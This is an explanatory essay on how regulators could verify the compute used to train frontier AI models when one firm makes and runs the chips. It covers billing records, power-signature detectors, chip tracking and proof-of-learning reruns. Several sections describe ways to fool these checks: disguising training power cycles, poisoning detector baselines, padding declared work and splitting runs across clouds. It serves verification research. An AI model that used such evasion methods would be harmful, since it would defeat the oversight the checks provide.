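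Disguising training also raises the developer's costs. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text, because the model must also work backwards to calculate how to adjust its parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. A developer can spread the extra energy use over a longer period or hide it among other work, but it then needs more chips or time. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this would be uneconomic at the scale of a frontier model.

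It is unclear how well the result carries over to TPUs and Trainium. Both the MIT data and Rahman and Tajdari's came from Nvidia GPUs. Their tests also assume that a cloud customer cannot tamper with the readings, but the documented utilisation readings for TPUs and Trainium come from software inside the customer's machine. An operator could rely more on power and network readings, which it can take from outside the machine, but it would have to show that a classifier using only those readings still works.

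Google and Amazon have an advantage in building such a classifier. Heim and colleagues recommend that operators collect labelled examples for each hardware configuration on which a customer could train a frontier model, and that operators with similar equipment pool their data. Google already trains and serves its own models on TPUs, so it has many labelled examples and would not need a competitor's data.

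### Developers that use several clouds

The main objection to relying on one record-keeper is that large developers use more than one. Anthropic divides its work among TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, so Google can have a complete record of Anthropic's TPU use in its cloud and still know nothing about the rest of its work. Ansari identifies this as the main limitation of billing records, which cover one operator at a time.

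If a developer trains one model with 4 × 10^24 operations in each of three clouds, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over the EU threshold, but no operator has a record of more than 4 × 10^24. The developer probably wouldn't run all three parts at once, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly between distant sites. It could run them in sequence by moving the partly trained model from one cloud to the next.

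Heim and colleagues reply, among other things, that operators meter the data entering and leaving their clusters, so they might notice a model being moved. Such a move would be weak evidence against a company like Anthropic, which has ordinary reasons to move models between the clouds where it serves them.

An operator can also track how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total. A developer needs about 700 Ironwood chips, running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, to perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. If Google notified the regulator about every customer with that many, it would catch a developer that trained at full speed on TPUs for a month and then moved elsewhere. But it would also flag customers who did not intend to train a model above the threshold.

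Heim and colleagues also argue that the level of the threshold can make splitting impractical. Each generation of frontier models has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next model among more than ten operators to stay below it at each one, and few operators have enough chips. The argument is sound for a model that needs ten times the threshold, but much weaker for one that needs only a little more than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^25 between two clouds and stay below the threshold in both.

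Operators could address the problem directly by sharing their records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform like those that US financial institutions use to exchange information about suspected fraud. Amazon would enter Anthropic's use of Trainium, Google would enter Anthropic's use of TPUs, and other clouds would do the same for Nvidia GPUs. The platform would add up the figures. It would need reliable checks on customers' identities, because a developer could open accounts under different company names.

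Sharing usage figures between clouds could do considerable commercial harm. Google and Amazon compete for Anthropic's business, and Google's own models compete with Anthropic's. If Amazon told Google how many Trainium chips Anthropic was using, Google would learn about both a rival cloud's sales and a rival developer's plans. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing such details could raise antitrust problems, and call for a technical system to protect the details. The operators could avoid showing each other anything by reporting separately to the regulator, which would add up their figures. Avellar and Grunewald already propose that each cloud report its customers' totals to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor twice a year.

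Adding up totals from different chips also loses some of the advantage of having one operator per chip. Google's TensorCore utilisation, the FLOP figure from Amazon's Neuron software and the counters on an Nvidia GPU are different measurements, so the regulator would have to reconcile them. It would have a few definitions to reconcile instead of dozens, as long as each maker's chips stayed in its own cloud.

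For Google DeepMind, nearly all the records may already be in one place. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping duties to internal use like this, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it had no customer. They recognise that their scheme is weaker here, because a company that is both operator and developer has a strong incentive to report falsely. They therefore recommend more outside scrutiny, including whistleblower protection and direct inspections.

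## The case that one record-keeper makes the figure harder to verify

If Google's allocation records, telemetry and reported total for a Gemini training run agree, they may all be accurate, or Google may have altered all three to match.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for firms to be able to make claims about their computing use, including particular training runs, that outsiders can verify. Nobody can yet do this well on any accelerator, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems. The argument against Google's and Amazon's arrangement is that it makes this harder by removing evidence a checker would have if separate firms made and ran the chips.

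The argument is about whether anyone outside Google or AWS could tell if either company falsified its TPU or Trainium readings. There is no public case of either doing so.

### How many firms would have to agree

When a developer rents Nvidia GPUs from AWS, three firms have records: Nvidia, Amazon and the developer. When Anthropic rents TPUs from Google or Trainium chips from Amazon, two firms have records. When Google trains Gemini on TPUs, only Google does. The table gives examples of false statements and lists, for each one, the firms that would have to take part so that no other firm's records contradicted it.

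| Arrangement | False statement | Firms that would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Developer rents Nvidia GPUs from AWS | Amazon has fewer GPUs than it really does | Amazon and Nvidia |
| Developer rents Nvidia GPUs from AWS | The developer used the GPUs for fewer hours | Amazon and the developer |
| Anthropic rents TPUs from Google | Anthropic used the TPUs for fewer hours | Google and Anthropic |
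| Anthropic rents TPUs from Google | The TPUs ran at lower utilisation | Anthropic, if it alters the readings in its own machines |
| Google trains Gemini on TPUs | Google used fewer chips, for fewer hours, at lower utilisation or for another purpose | Google |

Having Nvidia as a third company adds less protection than it might seem to. Nvidia has no record of who used a GPU, so Amazon and the developer could understate the hours without Nvidia's help, just as Google and Anthropic could. An independent chipmaker can help a checker confirm the number of chips and what the counters mean, but it can hardly help with the hours.

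Anthropic could not credibly understate its compute by much if it misreported only its utilisation. Suppose a customer rents a full pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips for 30 days and performs 4.4 × 10^25 operations. To report a total below the EU's threshold of 10^25, it would have to claim that the chips ran at about 9% of their peak 8-bit rate, which no competent developer would tolerate for a month. If it also claimed to have used 16-bit arithmetic, the utilisation it had to report would rise to about 18%, which is more believable. To understate the total further, it would need a false count of chip-hours, which would require Google's cooperation.

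Google could under-report the compute used to train its own models without a partner's help and without hiding any chips. Training a model on 20,000 Ironwood chips for 60 days, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would take about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. If Google recorded half the chips as serving finished models to users, the reported total would be about 9.6 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order. The number of chips and the electricity they drew would be the same in both accounts. If a cloud customer had trained the model, it would at least have its own record of what it ran.

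Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic, so even the two firms in the middle case are not fully independent. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Amazon had committed $8 billion by November 2024, also for a minority stake. Anthropic has since raised much more money, so both firms' percentage stakes may have changed.

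An investor in Anthropic gains if the company avoids a costly legal duty. But Google also sells competing models, so it would gain if Anthropic had to comply. Renting chips to Anthropic probably matters more to Google and Amazon than investment or competition, since Anthropic has committed to gigawatts of capacity from both and neither would want to lose such a large customer.

### Who gains from a high figure and who from a low one

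Tople, Park and colleagues (2019) observe in *VERICOUNT* that cloud providers and their clients both have an incentive to manipulate claims about resource use. The operator gains from a high count on a bill and the customer gains from a low one, so each has a reason to catch the other's errors.

A regulatory threshold instead gives the developer a reason to undercount, and the reason is stronger the closer the developer is to the threshold. A company that has trained on tens of thousands of current chips for months cannot plausibly claim to be under 10^25 operations, so it has little reason to understate its total. A developer at 1.2 × 10^25 has more reason to do so. If a law or treaty ever capped the computing in a training run, every frontier developer would have a reason to undercount.

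For rented chips, the invoice makes underreporting harder. Google wants to be paid for every chip-hour Anthropic used, so the number it gives a regulator should match the number it bills. To underreport chip-hours without losing revenue, Google would have to keep two sets of records or raise the price per chip-hour. It could bill 3.3 million chip-hours at $2 instead of 6.6 million at $1. The total would be the same, and a financial auditor who confirmed the payment would have no reason to doubt the hours. Large customers negotiate their prices in private, so an outsider would not know that $2 was too high. But both companies would have to agree to the scheme, and some staff at both would know about it.

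Internal use produces no outside bill. Google may charge its own teams for chips, but that only moves money within Alphabet, its parent company. A team might complain to its managers if it were overcharged, but it would have no reason to report an undercount to a regulator.

Even when it uses the chips internally, Google has a strong reason to keep accurate records. It has spent heavily on its fleet and wants to know where the capacity goes, which is why it built the measures that Wongpanich and colleagues describe. These records offer some protection against misreporting, because an inspector or a whistleblower could find them, but they do not help a checker who sees only the total that Google chooses to report.

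### A counter that nobody else can test

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a reference of known accuracy. Repeating a measurement doesn't provide that comparison. If every TPU counted 20% too few operations, their readings would still agree with one another and with the totals Google calculated from them.

Even without tampering, a compute counter's reading depends on which operations the chip's maker chooses to count. An AI accelerator's arithmetic units process numbers in blocks of a fixed size. If a developer's table does not fill the last block, the software pads it with zeros, which the chip multiplies like any other numbers. If a unit handles 256 columns at a time and the table has 130, only 51% of the multiplications do useful work. The maker has to decide whether to count the rest, and by changing that decision it could nearly halve the reading for that job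 without altering any record. It also has to decide whether to count calculations that a program repeats to save memory and work that is lost when a job crashes.

A maker could publish all these definitions, and a regulator could require it to, but the regulator would still want someone to confirm that the chip follows them. An independent laboratory can buy an H100, put it in its own server, choose its own software and measure the power at the socket. No laboratory could buy a TPU for most of the chip's history, and none can buy a Trainium chip before late 2027.

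A laboratory can partly test Google's utilisation metric by renting an Ironwood chip and timing a job with a known number of operations. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations on any chip. With *n* = 16,384, that is 8.8 × 10^12 operations, which would take about 3.8 milliseconds at Ironwood's peak 16-bit rate. If the job takes 5 milliseconds by the laboratory's own clock, the chip achieved about 76% of its peak. Google's metric should show roughly the same percentage when the laboratory repeats the job for several minutes.

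A test on rented chips can catch a counter that is badly wrong for everyone, so "uncalibrated" is slightly too strong for TPUs and Trainium chips in the cloud. But Google would still supply the machine, the compiler and the library that reads the chip, and it would know which customer was renting. The test also would not check the chips Google uses to train Gemini, which may run different versions of the software.

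### What computer scientists have proposed

Customers had the same worry about ordinary cloud computing long before governments became interested in AI. *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* (Mihoob and Shrivastava, 2011) pointed out that cloud providers measure their customers' usage themselves, whereas gas and electricity customers have meters that they trust. Mihoob and Shrivastava examined how two widely used services calculated their charges, and asked whether a customer could collect all the same data independently. They identified several reasons why the two sides' figures might differ even if both were honest.

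Dishonest metering proved technically easy. Liu and Ding's *On Trustworthiness of CPU Usage Metering and Accounting* studied how operating systems record processor time and showed that a provider could inflate the recorded use. Researchers now call the problem "verifiable resource accounting", after a short workshop paper by Sekar and Maniatis, *Verifiable resource accounting for cloud computing services* (2011).

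Two years later, Sekar, Maniatis and several colleagues built a system called ALIBI. It puts a small monitoring program underneath the provider's software to track how much processor time and memory each customer's virtual machine receives. The monitor reports to the customer, who can compare its figures with the bill. The customer has to trust the monitor and the hardware that confirms the provider has loaded it unchanged. Tople and colleagues later objected that this still meant trusting a large amount of code.

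VeriCount, the system that Tople and colleagues built, puts the accounting inside an enclave, a part of a processor's memory that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. It uses SGX, Intel's version of an enclave. According to *AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019), SGX gets the time through software that the provider controls, so a dishonest provider can delay the answer and make a job appear to have run longer than it did. Another system, S-FaaS, avoids relying on this clock by running a second thread that only counts processor cycles, which doubles the processor time a job uses.

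Goltzsche and colleagues therefore stopped measuring time and counted instructions. Their system works in four steps:

- The customer compiles its program into WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that developers first used in web browsers.
- A tool adds counting code to the program. At the end of each stretch of instructions that has no branches, the new code increases a counter by the number of instructions in that stretch.
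- The provider runs the modified program in an SGX enclave, which neither side can alter without the other detecting it.
- The enclave produces a log of the instructions, memory and data transfers that the program used.

The program cannot change its own total because the tool stores that total in a variable that no other instruction can reach. The counter can also give slow instructions more weight. A square root, for example, takes more than 50 processor cycles, while about three quarters of the instruction types that Goltzsche and colleagues timed take fewer than 10.

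The AccTEE paper reports tests on 29 small numerical programs. Counting added 4% to the running time on average and 9% at worst. In the paper's other tests, which included factoring large numbers and classifying images, it added at most 10%. The enclave slowed programs much more. Programs inside it took 2.1 times as long on average as the same programs running normally, mostly because the processors of the time gave enclaves only 93 megabytes of fast protected memory.

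None of these systems measured an AI accelerator, and a training run on thousands of chips is far larger than a program that fits in 93 megabytes. AccTEE's log also covers only the program inside the enclave. Even with faster hardware, a provider and customer colluding to deceive a regulator could run part of the work outside the enclave and submit a genuine log of the rest.

Goltzsche and colleagues, one of whom worked at Intel, treat the provider and the customer as attackers who may do anything. Their most important assumption here is that Intel, which makes the chip and runs the service that confirms an enclave is genuine, can be trusted. This is reasonable when Intel is a third company with no interest in a particular bill. If Google ran the same design on its own chips in its own cloud, the customer would have to trust Google's hardware to check Google's records. When the customer is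 Google DeepMind, Google is the chipmaker, the provider and the customer, so none of the parties is independent of it.

Intel's independence did not make SGX secure. Ansari lists several attacks on it, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, and Goltzsche and colleagues excluded attacks of this general kind from their analysis. But a flaw in an independent company's chip is a different problem from a conflict of interest, and outside researchers found these flaws in processors that anyone could buy.

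Goltzsche and colleagues also give an example of a unit that only the provider can interpret. Clouds sell ordinary computing by the "virtual CPU", a standardised share of a processor. Each provider sets its own conversion between virtual and real CPUs and does not show it to customers, so a customer can count the virtual CPUs on its bill without knowing how much computing it bought.

### Over-reported tokens

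Paid AI services have a newer version of the billing problem. They charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes as a unit. The customer sees the finished text and a token count, and has to trust that the count is right.

In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Velasco and colleagues showed that a provider that charges by the token could overcharge customers by misreporting how many tokens a model produced. Most text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "income" as a single token, and the provider could report it as two, "in" and "come", doubling the charge for the same word. Requiring the provider to reveal more about how the model generated its answer makes the most profitable lie hard to calculate. But they devised a shortcut that still let a provider overcharge substantially without raising suspicion, and that cost less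 to run than it earned. They did not accuse any company of doing this.

Their remedy is to charge by the character. Customers can count the characters in the text they receive, so the provider no longer controls the only count. This fails when the provider hides the text. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some services charge for these tokens without showing them. In *CoIn* (2025), Sun and colleagues proposed that providers commit to a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden tokens, which an auditor could then sample. In their tests, the method caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

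An accelerator's operations are more like the hidden tokens than the visible ones. A finished model does not come with a list of the operations that produced it, so a regulator who receives the model cannot count them. A token provider wants a high count, and its paying customers have a reason to catch an inflated one. A developer near a threshold wants a low count instead, and there may be nobody with a similar reason to check it.

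### The energy used by a Gemini prompt

Google's best-known measurement of its own AI computing is of energy use. In August 2025 it published a technical paper estimating that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. The accelerators used 58% of the electricity. Most of the rest went to the servers' ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling and other building overheads.

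Only Google could have made this measurement, because it required power readings from TPU servers in normal service, a record of which machines were handling Gemini prompts, and the number of prompts. Researchers elsewhere had been making estimates by running openly available models on Nvidia GPUs. Google argued that many public estimates counted only the active accelerators and so left out real energy use. It said that narrower method would have put its own figure at 0.10 watt-hours. The same prompts on the same chips therefore gave figures that differed by a factor of 2.4, depending on what Google included.

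Shaolei Ren, who studies the water use of data centres at the University of California, Riverside, pointed out that Google had counted the water that cools its buildings but not the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. Other critics objected that the carbon figure credited Google for the clean energy it buys, instead of reflecting the grids that supply its data centres.

Google also reported a median and did not say how many prompts it handles, so nobody else could work out a total. An average can be much higher than a median. If 90 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and ten long ones use 5 each, the median is 0.24 but the average is about 0.72. Google chose the median because a few unusually demanding prompts would distort an average. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much electricity Gemini uses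 in total.

Google published more detail than most of its competitors had, and nothing suggests that its readings were wrong. But critics could argue only about definitions and omissions, and none of them could check the 0.24 figure itself. A regulator with a figure for the operations in a Gemini training run would be in a similar position, except that the run would have happened once, months earlier, and Google would have more to lose from a high number.

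### Contracts, securities law and reputation

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that Google and Amazon have strong reasons to keep honest records. Their contracts require them to bill customers correctly, and a developer as large as Anthropic has the staff and logs to check. Both companies are publicly traded, so deliberately false accounts could bring investor lawsuits and charges against executives. Businesses also trust them with their data and systems, and evidence that either company had fabricated usage records would damage a cloud business worth far more than any benefit from helping one developer avoid a reporting duty.

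This reply is persuasive about crude fabrication, especially of records of chip-hours a customer has paid for. Many employees use those records for billing, repairs and planning, and any of them might notice or report a change.

Legal deterrence against misreporting is weaker where no customer or investor relies on the number. Securities law protects investors from misstatements that matter to them, and auditors check revenue and assets, but a company's accounts do not include the number of operations used to train a Gemini model. Anthropic has rights under its contracts with Google, but it would not enforce them against an undercount that suited it. Securities law and contracts also do little to stop a firm from choosing a favourable definition of what counts. A firm could leave out failed runs or classify an early stage of training as an experiment, and everyone involved might sincerely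 think the choice was reasonable.

Volkswagen had investors, regulators and a reputation to protect, yet it fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Those tests used real instruments, but they measured only the reduced emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between test and road emissions in 2014 by driving ordinary cars on public roads with their own instruments on board.

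## Whether outside evidence can expose a false figure

The researchers who caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests could drive the cars and attach their own instruments. Someone who doubts a compute figure from Google or Amazon can only check it against the electricity a site draws, records of how many chips the maker received, an independent developer's logs, and a rerun of part of the training. Electricity and chip records can expose a report that leaves out many chips, but they show little about what the chips were doing. A rerun can confirm the work a developer declared, but for TPUs and Trainium the firm under suspicion would usually have to supply the hardware.

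### Electricity and the number of active chips

A site's electricity supply limits how many chips can run there, and an electricity company or an inspector can measure it without using Google's software. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power, and that infrared imaging could reveal undeclared ones by their heat.

The training run in the earlier example, on 20,000 Ironwood chips for 60 days, performs about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. If, for illustration, each chip draws 1,000 watts while training, including its share of the servers and network, and 300 watts when idle, and cooling and other building loads add 10%, then a full pod of 9,216 chips draws about 10 megawatts while training and the 20,000 chips draw 22. If Google reported that half of the 20,000 had been idle, a checker would expect a draw of 14.3 megawatts and would want to know what used the other 7.7.

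A smaller lie could go undetected. If the checker's estimate might be wrong by 10%, or 2.2 megawatts, Google could pass off about 2,900 working chips as idle. In 60 days those chips could perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold. Google could hide more chips at a larger site. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 10% error would hide about 14,000, which could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations in the same 60 days.

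Hidden power cables and unmetered generators would defeat the check, so inspectors would have to look for them. Google could also evade the check by falsely reporting that the chips were serving models to users, since busy chips draw a lot of power whatever they are doing.

Power readings also can't be converted reliably into operation counts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chip's power draw depends on its number format, its clock speed and how much data it moves to and from memory. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. One power reading may therefore be consistent with several amounts of work, depending on the type of job. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could account for the reading by producing the results of a job that fits it.

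### Recognising training by its power pattern

Power readings can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the cycle even as its speed changes. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, because slower readings average out the cycle.

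In their simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight disguises. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, a developer using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

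These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre's power, and a real site could differ. Operators already try to reduce these power swings for engineering reasons, which could make the cycle fainter. Other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector. A detection shows only that training took place, not how many operations it used.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported measurements from a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson clamped a probe to the GPU's power supply, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and trained a model to recognize permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training,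 including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation samples and 0.1% of idle samples.

The method fails if the operator can corrupt the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The model then missed every sample of one disguised run and raised no false alarms that might have warned the checker. If Google ran the chips while the recordings were made, the checker would need to know that the chips were running only permitted work.

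Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that an inspector review the code while recording the power draw, and later check only that the power still matches. Without that review, they expect many such methods to be easy to fool, for example by running training 20% slower so that it resembles inference. Kimpson's two newer studies suggest that hiding training can slow it by much more than that, but neither tested a TPU or Trainium chip.

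### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Google and Amazon design their chips but rely on other companies to manufacture them. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates AI chip production. Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, keeps its own commercial records. If Google understated how many TPUs it had received, the discrepancy could show up in its suppliers' records.

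The best point to count chips is after packaging and testing, because some chips on each silicon wafer are faulty and a count of wafers doesn't show how many. If a factory made 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, and between 60% and 80% of the chips worked, the number of working chips could be anywhere from 360,000 to 480,000.

Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that governments track AI chips from the factory to their final owner. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the required chips at the time, so Shavit considered monitoring their production lines feasible. Each chip would have a unique identifier in a directory of owners, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips to confirm that their owners still had them. Suppliers do not publish such detailed records, so a checker would need legal powers or the companies' cooperation to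 see them.

Even an accurate chip count would reveal little about one training run at a company of Google's size. Epoch AI estimates that Google has TPUs equivalent to roughly 3.75 million Nvidia H100s. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10^25 operations in about an hour. A 1% error in the count would be equivalent to about 16,000 Ironwood chips, which could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 60 days.

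Chip counts are more useful for catching an undeclared data centre. If the suppliers delivered 500,000 chips and Google's declared sites contain 400,000, Google has to explain the other 100,000. Some may be spare, broken or in transit, and an inspector can ask to see them.

### A developer's logs against the operator's ledger

When Anthropic trains on Google's TPUs, it has its own record of the model's size and the number of training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers it learns. From this record, a checker can estimate the operations without using Google's figures:

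*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed*

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and training on it takes about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters for 625,000 steps of 16 million tokens each, for a total of 10 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the developer rented a full Ironwood pod for 30 days, the checker can calculate utilisation by dividing the operations by the most the pod could have performed in that time. The table shows the utilisation the two records imply if Google's ledger is accurate, and if it omits some chip-hours.

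| Share of the true chip-hours in Google's ledger | Implied utilisation, 8-bit | Implied utilisation, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 44% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% |
| 50% | 44% | 87% |
| 25% | 87% | 174% |

No chip can run at 174% of its peak, and 87% would be implausible for a large training run, since Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves around 50% utilisation. The comparison would therefore expose a ledger that left out half the chip-hours if the developer used 16-bit arithmetic. But if the checker did not know the number format, Google could claim that the job had used 8-bit arithmetic, and the calculated utilisation would then be 44%, which would look normal.

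The comparison is weaker if the developer is the one understating its work. If it reported half the steps and Google's ledger was accurate, the implied utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would fall from 44% to 22%. The developer could blame inefficient software or say it had spent the rest of the time on experiments. A checker would need the job's utilisation readings or a closer look at the training to challenge either explanation.

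If Google and the developer both halved their figures, the implied utilisation would not change. For Gemini, Google has both the ledger and the training logs, so it could make them match by itself.

The audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose could easily miss a figure that the operator has falsified. It compares the operator's usage figures with the chip-hours billed, which can catch mistakes, but the operator supplies both. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that companies could falsify the records that most of the proposed checks rely on.

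### Rerunning part of the training

A checker can test a training log by repeating some of the training. Shavit adapted this idea to the enforcement of rules on AI from "proof of learning", a method that other researchers had proposed in 2021 for showing who had trained a model. In Shavit's version:

- Software on each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the model's numbers changed.
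- The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint they find.
- The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, starts from the earlier one, repeats the training steps between them and compares the result with the later one.

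The developer would first give the checker only fingerprints of the transcript, which commit the developer to one version without revealing the contents. The rerun would happen on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The checker would learn whether the results matched without seeing the data or the model.

To support a compute figure, the transcript has to cover the whole run. A developer might try to lower its total by leaving out the first half and presenting the half-trained model as the starting point. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that a known program generates from a short seed. The checker could generate the same numbers and see that a half-trained model does not match them.

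The checker can rerun a random sample of the run instead of all of it. Suppose the run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations took 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the developer faked a tenth of the 1,000 segments between checkpoints. Rerunning 22 randomly chosen segments would give the checker a 90% chance of including at least one fake. That would take about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or 26 days on 1,000 Ironwood chips at 40% utilisation. Checking single steps instead of segments would take a hundredth of the computation, but the developer would have to save far more checkpoints, each of which might take up terabytes.

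A random sample will probably miss a forgery confined to one place, such as a point where the developer has joined records from two runs. Baker and colleagues also recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. They suggest checking whether the model performs unusually well on its most recent training data, as a genuine checkpoint should. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and some researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks by the time Shavit wrote.

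### Getting the same answer twice

An honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because computers round after each addition. When rounding to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips may add their results in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over many steps.

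*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for detecting faked training, spot-checks short segments because two genuine full runs produce different models if they start from different random points. A few steps from a fixed starting state, on fixed data, should give the same result apart from rounding. The checker then has to choose a tolerance large enough to accept honest runs but not so large that it makes forgery easier.

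Deterministic arithmetic, which gives exactly the same result every time, would remove the need for a tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how two parties with different Nvidia GPUs can get identical results. The developer trains at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and records its rounding decisions so that the checker can follow them. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

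Open-1B is a language model released with its training data and checkpoints. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that anyone can repeat any step of its initial training and get exactly the same result on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs or Apple GPUs. Making the training repeatable in this way meant that its main matrix calculations ran several times slower than standard ones. A frontier developer would be unlikely to accept that slowdown for a run that already takes months.

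Neither project covered TPUs or Trainium. A checker could test whether a TPU job is repeatable by running the same segment twice with the same compiler and arrangement of chips. If the results were identical, the checker could require an exact match from the developer. This would make it much easier to distinguish forgery from rounding differences, provided the checker could trust the chips used for the test.

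### Accounting for the rest of the chips

A successful rerun shows that a declared training run took place, but Google could have done another run without declaring it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose checking that declared work accounts for nearly all of the available chip time.

Rerunning a sample of the prompts a cloud operator says it served could expose a false report that power readings and chip counts would probably miss. If Google recorded 10,000 of its 20,000 training chips as serving users, it would have to produce enough prompts and answers to account for those chips over 60 days, and the checker could rerun a sample. To stop an operator from inventing the prompts later, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Both sides would have to trust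 the device or be able to monitor it. The device would not directly prevent hidden training, but it would make it harder to move the results out unnoticed.

Google could still make its declared work look larger than it was, for example by submitting the same job twice or adding calculations it never ran. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicates and inspect the code, but they consider padded code the hardest of these tricks to counter.

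Uncertainty about utilisation could also hide computation. If the checker assumes that declared jobs ran at 40% utilisation when they really ran at 50%, it will overestimate their chip time by a quarter. On 20,000 Ironwood chips over 60 days, that would leave room for 4.8 × 10^25 hidden operations. Assuming a higher utilisation would prevent this, but an honest developer with less efficient software might then be unable to account for all its chip time.

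Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to keep some chips out of a large training run without accounting for their work. An operator could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections to chips outside the group. Inspectors could check the network equipment without reading any code. But the slow connections could also prevent legitimate uses, such as serving models that handle images or video.

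### The checker's hardware

A checker could build its own cluster of Nvidia GPUs to rerun work, but it would have to rent Trainium chips from Amazon. It would also have to rent TPUs from Google if it could not obtain its own.

Renting the chips makes the rerun much weaker evidence, because Google would control the machines and the software, as it would in a test of the chip's counters. Google would also have the checkpoint that the checker expected to see, so a dishonest system could return that checkpoint without doing the training. Baker and colleagues describe a similar attack in which a developer's code overwrites the model with results it calculated earlier.

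A checker could change some of the training data to catch a system that only returned a stored answer, because genuine training would then produce a different checkpoint. But to know whether the new checkpoint was correct, the checker would need a result from hardware that Google did not control. It could repeat a few steps on GPUs or CPUs, but would have to allow for differences in rounding.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure methods for rerunning work need at least two more years of development. Shavit's version also relies on the chipmaker's software to save fingerprints on each chip. Shavit warned that a chipmaker and a developer could together build in a hidden way to disable this software. Google is both the chipmaker and the developer when it trains Gemini on TPUs.

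## Whether the chip can vouch for its own readings

A checker who has to rent TPUs from Google or Trainium chips from Amazon would have less to worry about if each chip could sign a record of the operations it performed. Computers can already sign statements about the software they run, a process called attestation. Google uses it for some of its TPU servers, and Amazon offers it for cloud machines. Neither company has publicly described an accelerator that signs a count of its own operations. Even if an accelerator did, the firm that runs the cloud would also have made the counter and issued the key that signs its readings.

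### How attestation works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever has the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed. Attestation uses such keys in four steps:

1. The maker puts a private key in the chip at the factory, or the chip generates one itself. The maker then signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
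2. When the chip starts, permanent code takes a fingerprint of the first piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this a measured boot, and they call the protected hardware where it begins the root of trust.
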